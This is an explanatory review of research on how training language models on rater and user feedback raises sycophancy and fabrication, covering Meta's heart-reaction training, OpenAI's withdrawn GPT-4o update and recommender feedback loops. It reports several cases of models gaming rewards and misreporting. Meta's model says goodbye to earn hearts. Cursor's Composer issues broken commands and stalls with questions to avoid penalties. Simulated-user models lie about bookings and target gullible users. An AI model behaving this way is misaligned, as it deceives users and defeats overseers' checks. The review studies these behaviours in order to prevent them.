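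Shapira and colleagues divided the requests into those where the average tilt favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased in the first group and decreased in the second. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so some relationship was expected. But the tilt measured on one model's replies predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another's, so a company could measure the tilt before training.

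Training can increase sycophancy overall even though the tilt favoured correction on most requests. Suppose the reward gap is 0.5 in favour of the false answer on 35 per cent of requests and 0.5 against it on the other 65 per cent, and that the model starts with 20 per cent false answers everywhere. At β = 1 the overall share of false answers falls slightly, to 19 per cent. At β = 4 it rises to 25 per cent, because the model now gives the false answer on many more requests in the first group, while the share in the second can't fall below zero. As training gets stronger, the overall share would approach 35 per cent. A model that started with 50 per cent false answers would improve under the same conditions.

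This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the training of Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. The two procedures started from different models and used different requests. The reward model accounts for only part of the sycophancy, which was already present when this stage of training began.

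### How much was there before?

Since training reweights existing answers, it matters where the flattering ones come from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced this in three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent, before and after the preference stage.

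| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test with objectively correct answers, which is closest to the river case, it lowered the score in two of the three families. The researchers also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The individual datasets that activated it most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

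This is strong evidence that preference data did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but weaker evidence that preferences are harmless. In all three families, the answers that the preference data marked as better scored higher on the same internal pattern than those marked as worse. Many of the supervised fine-tuning examples also came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so earlier raters may have influenced these models indirectly. On the opinion test, a model that already agrees with the user 92 per cent of the time has little room to get worse.

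Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile studies that trace sycophancy to different training stages. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and distinguished deferring to a claim that appears with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up an answer when the user objects afterwards. Every model that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and these models deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. They largely kept their answers when the user objected, while every version with later training dropped them more often.

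Many tests of sycophancy measure either whether a model agrees with a belief the user has stated or whether it gives way when the user objects, and report a single rate. The river reader's case resembles the first, because she states her interest before the model writes the briefing and never objects to anything. If a declared hope works like a stated belief, a pilot would begin with a model that already leans towards good news, and the ratings would act on that tendency.

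### When the person who asks is also the rater

Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to somebody else's misconception, whereas each user in a pilot judges answers to her own request. Shapira and colleagues think this could make a difference. They distinguish two reasons a rater might favour agreement. The rater may find a supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct, which they call self-agreement.

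If self-agreement is an important cause, the bias should be strongest in author-coupled rating, because the user always holds the misconception in their own prompt and an independent rater only sometimes shares it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled rating leads to more sycophantic reward models, and to more sycophantic language models after training. That would affect both pilot feedback and training on users' live reactions. They do not test the conjecture in their paper, and no controlled test has turned up so far.

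The closest later evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users. On moral claims that the graders considered invalid, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One would expect this pattern if people especially like answers that take their side.

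Other figures from the same study don't fit so well. On disputed factual claims, and across all claims, the margin was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were also told to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, so they were not clearly independent raters. A proper test would show the same answers to the person who asked and to a stranger, and compare their choices.

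The opposite may happen in some cases, because the person who asks often knows more about the subject than a stranger would. A subscriber who walks by the river every day might notice that it still smells and give the cheerful item a low rating. When the user's belief is true, rewarding agreement with it also rewards the truth. The conjecture also concerns mistaken beliefs, whereas the river reader has only a hope.

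Collecting more ratings won't remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this about paid raters who work under the same conditions. If those conditions affect everyone's judgement in the same way, the raters will still agree with one another, and a quality check that looks for disagreement won't detect the bias. The early users of a briefing tool may also share a bias. If most of them signed up because they were enthusiastic about their chosen causes, they could almost unanimously rate an invented success as excellent.

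### A penalty for agreeing with errors

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward before training. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a false view that the user has stated or implied, and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

r′ = r − λA

The penalty λ should be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. For a single request, its value is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

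where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. If this comes out negative, training already favours the correction and the penalty is zero. In the worked example, m₁ is e^(0.5β) times m₀, so λ is 0.5, exactly the advantage that the false answer had. With the penalty in place, its share stays at 20 per cent.

The correction gives the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree with false views no more often than the starting model does. It therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the raters liked, such as clear writing. But it only prevents an increase in agreement with false views, so a model that fabricated a fifth of its figures before the pilot would continue to do so.

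Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all requests that contain a false view. This only keeps agreement from rising on average, so agreement can still rise on some requests if it falls on others. They did not try either version in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N then selected fewer sycophantic answers.

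The weak point in penalising agreement with false claims is detecting it reliably and at scale. A detector must first establish that the user is wrong, since penalising agreement with a user who is right would train the model to dispute correct claims. It must also recognise agreement that an answer only implies, for instance by leaving out the evidence against the user's view. If the detector consistently misses some forms of agreement, training will favour answers that use them.

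The river case is even harder because the reader made no false claim for the detector to find. To penalise the 40 per cent figure, the detector would need information showing that nobody has measured the pollution. A company with that information could check the figure directly and would have less need of a penalty for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that needs no detector. Before the reward model scored an answer, they added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. The altered reward model selected less sycophantic answers than the original. On the hardest misconceptions, when the original reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, its choice supported the misconception about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge of truth still chose such an answer about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because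 none of the 4,096 answers in those cases contained a correction.

Companies can also replace human raters with language models that grade answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see this as one way to avoid inheriting people's biases, but the criteria can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for desirable-sounding values that might lead an automated judge to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised these values and compared it with versions whose judges played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the judges that emphasised the values. When the researchers picked values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

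## What happened when live user feedback became a training signal?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on user reactions. Users liked the new versions better in tests, but Meta's most heavily trained version started saying goodbye for no reason, and OpenAI's became so flattering that the company withdrew it. Neither company has published figures on whether its model also made up more facts. In a study by Williams and colleagues, models rewarded by simulated users did learn to report things that had not happened.

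### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama model on heart emojis from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They used feedback from ordinary users because paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what those users want. Users can press and hold a message to choose a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand.

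The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who give many hearts may simply enjoy chatbots.

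Meta then trained a small reward model on a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a response was to get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Meta could therefore estimate how much users would like a new version before they tried it.

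Training combined the heart reward with helpfulness and safety rewards based on annotators' judgements. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then gave users one of the three resulting versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
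| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that a million responses from the baseline received about 1,000, compared with 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Even at this scale, the confidence interval for the moderate version's gain ran from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. A pilot that sent 20 messages to each of 500 people would collect about ten hearts, far too few to compare two versions, so a small company would have to ask its users for ratings more actively.

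Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The baseline scored 0.25 higher than the aggressive version on the helpfulness model. If that gap were the same on every prompt, then under the Bradley–Terry model the baseline's answer would win about 56 per cent of comparisons (σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56), which is a real loss for the aggressive version but a smaller one than "16 per cent" suggests. Against the moderate version, the baseline would win about 52 per cent.

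The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward through something that often accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. If precise figures usually appear in the river items that readers like, invented figures could earn a reward the same way.

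### A reward model that was poor at recognising facts

In an appendix, the researchers report reading through responses that had received hearts and finding encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. The reward model gave high scores to emotional language and farewells, but it appeared to be poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, though the paper gives no figure for this. The model was given only the conversation, so it had no source to check an answer against.

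Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance result, such a reward makes false answers more common only if they tend to have some other quality the reward favours. For the river item, that quality could be cheerfulness, since an invented success is more cheerful than news that nobody has published any results. The reward model also tended to score refusals lower, even appropriate ones, because users rarely put a heart on them. It might also score an honest "no data yet" lower, although Han and colleagues did not test this.

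They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They also advise companies that use it to approve releases to check factuality, helpfulness and safety separately. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open whether training can change a model's tone without affecting its factual accuracy.

### Can a warmer tone make answers less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's responses in a warmer style and told it to keep the content exactly the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

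The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, and the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

To test whether retraining on any new style would damage the models, the researchers also retrained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These cold models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average gap only to 7.0 points. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a company that reran only those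 tests would have missed most of the damage.

Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but it still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs. This matters for a company that rents its model, because it can usually change the instructions but not the training.

These results make it risky to assume that hearts affect only tone, but they don't show that Meta's training made its model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate warm examples and didn't reward them for being right. Meta rewarded its models for helpfulness, which may have protected accuracy somewhat. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy, and they suggest that training could reward both warmth and accuracy. A factual test of Meta's three versions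 would help settle the question, but Han and colleagues' table of results for those versions doesn't include one.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

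Meta's weights show how a new signal can weaken an old one. Helpfulness and safety made up all of the weight when hearts had none. Giving hearts a weight of 0.3 cut that share to 77 per cent (1.0 out of 1.3), although the weights on helpfulness and safety had not changed. OpenAI has not published its weights, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for GPT-4o.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which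 took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision in more detail, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that when these were A/B tested, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily.

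The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that this team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests, but the newspaper's sources describe a much more specific warning than OpenAI does.

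User approval therefore influenced the release twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose HH over the other finalists. After the launch, OpenAI teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

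Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly blamed the flattery on "the last couple of" updates, not just HH.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of the signals. The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o. People involved called the method "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement in internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. This suggests that users' choices did little to reward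 ability in those subjects, not that they made the model worse at them.

The newsletter Interconnects named users' rating of responses to their own prompts as the suspected cause, and Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. The GPT-4o update fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained on feedback from independent raters.

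The update is strong evidence that a large company can train on user approval, see good A/B results and release a worse product. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no results in either of its accounts for a version with only the ratings added.

The two accounts also don't report how often the updated model stated false facts. Most of the examples that users shared showed praise and validation. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o encouraged someone who felt like both a god and a prophet, and a post by an author who said GPT-4o's feedback on his manuscript made him feel like Mark Twain. Excessive praise for a manuscript is poor judgement, but it doesn't necessarily include an invented fact.

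Some of the conversations from the spring and summer of 2025 that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe come closer. For example, ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. This was false, flattering and specific to him, so it counts as a tailored fabrication. But individual cases can't show whether training on user feedback made such statements more common, and the summer conversations took place after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

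### False bookings for simulated users

Williams and colleagues could measure false statements because they controlled every step, from the request to the rating to the retraining. Besides the chatbot that invented successful bookings, they trained models to talk with users as a therapist might, advise people who were considering something harmful, and answer political questions. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations.

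Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use when the user wanted to hear that it was fine, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems, so the result was not limited to one small model.

At first, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When the researchers left out this information and the two groups differed in some other way, the model still learned to target the gameable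 users.

If a small group of readers rewarded invented good news and the rest punished it, a briefing tool could learn to identify that group from reader profiles and invent good news only for them. In a pilot where 2 per cent of readers belonged to the group, only 2 per cent of all briefings would contain invented good news, even if every briefing sent to the group did.

Standard tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues gave their models Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. The tests used general questions, whereas the model had learned to misbehave in one kind of conversation with one kind of user.

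The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy conversations this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's test scores, so a company could easily have believed it had solved the problem.

The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, although none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Someone who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to complain that the booking failed, and the filter found nothing obviously wrong with the conversation.

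A filter for unsupported figures could have a similar effect on the river briefing. If it removed "40 per cent", readers might then reward a vague claim that volunteers are "making a real difference", which is much harder to check. This is a guess based on the booking result, and nobody seems to have tested it in a news product.

Since the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, the experiment can't show how many real people would respond the same way. The researchers call the set-up with harmful decisions unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful option went on to have a good experience and rated the chatbot well. They ran no trial with real people because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such models.

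Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators as support, but Chandna and colleagues' criticisms have since weakened it. Longer conversations are also largely untested. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with conversations of one or two steps.

The booking set-up is more realistic, but its conversations ended after two exchanges. A real traveller would soon notice that no ticket had arrived and might return to complain. The river reader has no similar moment when she finds out the truth, so in this respect the simulation is closer to her situation than to a traveller's.

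### Products that retrain again and again

Williams and colleagues repeated the cycle of feedback and training several times, and some companies now do this with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta used conversations with one version to help train the next and ran a week-long A/B test of each. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much they used them.

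The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two responses. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up and whether a user would continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for several reasons:

- People usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
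- People often gave no reaction to a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer instead, so the prediction models favoured long answers over questions.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of good and bad ratings from others. A prediction model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the response.
- The prediction models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier on.

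Meta therefore used the predictions only as additional scores when it ranked candidate responses for the training data. This still let user approval influence the model, but less strongly than a direct reward would have.

Training for the twelfth version followed the reward model too closely. The reward model scored it above the previous version on 70.7 per cent of user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but on only 43.7 per cent of internal conversations. Use of the characters fell by 2.9 per cent, and the model's use of emojis rose sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

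This safeguard relies on differences between the reward model's scores and actual engagement, so it would not detect false content that raised both. Nie and colleagues report scores on general knowledge tests only for versions before the public launch, so their results don't show whether later rounds affected accuracy. The product is also an unusual place to look for fabrication, because users often want a fictional character to make things up.

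### When users can tell that an answer is wrong

Programming tools are a more favourable case for live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

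Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings. It edits projects by issuing commands to other software, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. The model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

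Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people who need working code will complain and each attempt to cheat serves as a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. It also depends on users being able to tell when they haven't got it. A programmer often finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, but the river reader has no such test.

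Live feedback can even teach a model to hold back. Cursor's earlier Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and learns from which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor reports that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The model had apparently learned to make fewer suggestions that people would reject. A briefing tool could similarly learn to leave out unsourced figures if readers rated them badly, but readers would first have to recognise them.

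Other researchers try to learn from users' follow-up messages, which contain more information than a thumb or a heart. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's ability to improve an answer after seeing the user's follow-up. Training then teaches the model to give better answers without that message. In tests on real conversations, the method improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks without reducing other abilities.

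A reply such as "that's wrong, the project has no results yet" would be very useful to this kind of training, while "wonderful news!" would show only that the reader was pleased. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that a user's message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or may imply changes that should apply only in certain situations. For instance, a request for more good news about one river shouldn't alter how the model reports figures in general.

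### What OpenAI now wants to measure

OpenAI still uses feedback but says it interprets that feedback differently. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a later post about its aims for ChatGPT, it wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

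The pressure to please users has continued. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users missed its warmer predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

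Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up when people tire of flattery or find that advice has failed. Long-term satisfaction helps much less when the user never checks a false statement. The river reader could renew her subscription a year later, still pleased with the project's success, and the company would count her as a satisfied long-term user.

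## Do early feedback loops fix errors in place before anyone checks the facts?

The river reader may never check her briefing, but the company can still find the error. Whether it finds it in time depends on how long the effects of early praise last and when somebody compares the product's output with its sources. Early praise could have lasting effects if the first users differ from later ones, if their ratings influence later ratings, if the system retrains on behaviour it has shaped, or if dissatisfied users leave. The first two mechanisms have good evidence, the third rests mainly on simulations, and the fourth has hardly any direct evidence. The best-documented case on timing is the Washington Post's AI podcast, which the paper released even though its testers had failed most of the scripts.

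### The first users are often fans

People who sign up early usually have a reason to. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, modelled how this affects ratings and tested the model on book reviews. In the model, people can judge some features of a product before they buy it, such as a book's author, but they learn about its quality only afterwards. The earliest buyers are those who like what they can see in advance. If the same people also tend to be easier to please, the early ratings will be too high by

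bias = ρ × σ_q × (average x of early buyers − average x of everyone) / σ_x

Here x is how much a person likes the visible features, σ_x is the standard deviation of x, σ_q is the standard deviation of people's opinions of the product's quality, and ρ is the correlation between x and those opinions.

Suppose the briefing tool's appeal to potential readers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The company invites only the keenest fifth, whose average is 0.9. If ρ is 0.5 and opinions of quality have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the pilot's average rating will be about 0.7 points too high (0.5 × 1 × 0.4 / 0.29).

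The bias disappears if ρ is zero or if everyone joins at once, and it can be negative. Li and Hitt suggest that early buyers of computer games tolerate "beta" defects, but early adopters of some commercial software may be very sensitive to them. A briefing company that recruited water engineers for its pilot would probably get harsher ratings than from the public, and would hear about the 40 per cent figure sooner.

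The researchers then examined 2,203 hardback books on Amazon, with about 135,000 reviews. The average rating fell over time for 71 per cent of the books, rose for 18 per cent and showed no significant trend for the rest. Across all the books, the pattern was roughly

average rating after T weeks = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156T)

A typical book started at 4.31 stars, and its average fell to 4.12 after four weeks, 3.95 after twelve and 3.90 after half a year. These averages include all the reviews so far, so the newer reviews must have been lower still. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which friends of the author might have written, made almost no difference. Ratings were also more likely to fall for authors who had published more books, as one would expect if their fans bought first.

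For 427 of the books, the average rating dipped below its long-run level before recovering. The dip typically lasted from the sixth week to the nineteenth and was about 0.16 points deep. Li and Hitt attribute it to buyers who were persuaded by early reviews, didn't enjoy the books, and left low ratings.

So this bias corrects itself within a few months if the company keeps collecting ratings from a wider group. It does lasting damage only if the company makes an important decision first, and a four-week pilot would end with more than half of the initial excess remaining. The correction also relied on buyers who could tell that they were disappointed. A new subscriber with no special interest in rivers might rate the item lower because she found it dull, but she would be no more able to tell that the figure was false.

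An A/B test cancels out early readers' general goodwill, which raises both versions' scores equally, but their particular tastes still affect the result. If river lovers prefer the version with invented successes by 8 percentage points and ordinary subscribers have no preference, that version will still win a pilot among river lovers.

Companies may not want to correct for this. Li and Hitt point out that companies could benefit from pricing, advertising or designing a product so that the people most likely to praise it buy it first.

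### A random up-vote attracts more up-votes

High early ratings can also raise later ones directly. *Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reports an experiment on a social news website where users voted comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave some comments a first up-vote and others a first down-vote. Because the extra vote carried no information about quality, any later difference in ratings must have come from people seeing that vote.

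*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor 2013, in *Science*) reports that a false initial up-vote on a comment made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final scores by 25 per cent. A false down-vote had no overall effect on long-run scores, because some users followed it while others offset it by voting the comment back up.

The up-vote could have attracted voters who were more positive in general, or it could have changed how the same sort of people voted. Taylor and his colleagues followed individual users over time and found little sign that it attracted more positive voters. They did find that the share of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

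This is strong evidence about public ratings, but many personalised products keep ratings private. The river reader sees her own briefing but not what other people thought of it. The mechanism would matter if the company added a "most liked this week" section, where a cheerful item with an invented figure could collect votes from people who saw that others had approved. It might also affect the company's staff, who see the first week's ratings before they form a view of the product, but the experiment did not test that.

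### Retraining on behaviour the system has shaped

A recommender learns from what people choose, but people can choose only from what it shows them and tend to pick from the top of the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such a system repeatedly retraining on those choices.

Their simulation had 100 users, each with fixed tastes. Every item had a true value for every user, which the researchers call its utility. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, the one with the highest value of

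n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's position in the list and P is the part of its utility that the user can judge in advance. An item in second place has to seem 1.7 times as good as the first item to be chosen ahead of it, and an item in tenth place has to seem 6.3 times as good. According to *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool whose creators rebuilt this experiment, each run lasted 100 rounds. In one version, the recommender trained once, halfway through. In the other, it retrained in every round after the tenth.

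Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with one that listed items at random and an ideal one based on each user's true preferences. The feedback loop made users' choices more alike, and more rounds of retraining strengthened this effect, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less value from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

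At Cursor's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, a pilot could go through 90 rounds of retraining in less than three weeks.

The simulation doesn't involve false content, however. Its users knew, on average, about 98 per cent of an item's value in advance, but the order of the list still narrowed what they chose. This shows that a system can narrow people's choices even when they are good judges of what they want. In the river case, the reader is a poor judge of one important quality, and nobody has simulated this kind of system with readers like that.

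The same loop can distort a company's tests of its next version. Developers often use records of user behaviour on the old system to predict how a new one would perform. Chaney and colleagues warn that this favours new systems that resemble the old one. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites a test of this by Jadidinejad and colleagues, who used data from a platform that had shown users random items. They found a strong correlation between the system that had collected the feedback and any new model trained or evaluated on that feedback. For example, if the old system favoured popular items, the records were skewed towards them too.

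Suppose the briefing tool supplies a figure for every project during its pilot. The records then contain thousands of reactions to items with figures and none to items marked "no results yet". They would provide no evidence for a later version that marks such gaps, even if readers would have accepted it. The company could avoid this by showing items marked "no results yet" to a random group of readers from the start.

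Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the idea of a feedback loop from products to beliefs. Language models absorb people's beliefs from their writing, repeat them to users, and are later trained on text that those users wrote under the models' influence. The researchers propose that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. They explored the idea in simulations, then examined records of real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions were released.

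The drops in diversity are consistent with a feedback loop, but a new version may also change what people talk about by attracting different users or encouraging different tasks. Diversity can also fall without a loss of accuracy, since people converge when they all learn something true. The study supports the claim that models and users influence each other more strongly than it supports the claim that errors become permanent.

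### Who stays and who leaves

Users who dislike a product often stop using it and so stop rating it. The average rating then rises even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose the briefing company starts with 300 satisfied readers and 200 dissatisfied ones. Each week, 3 per cent of the satisfied readers and 15 per cent of the dissatisfied ones leave.

| | Satisfied readers | Dissatisfied readers | Share satisfied |
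|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| After 4 weeks | 266 | 104 | 72% |
| After 8 weeks | 235 | 54 | 81% |

A manager who saw only the last column would think the tool had improved a great deal. If the readers who catch fabrications are among those who leave, users will also catch a smaller share of errors over time, and the version with more fabrications could end up with the more satisfied audience.

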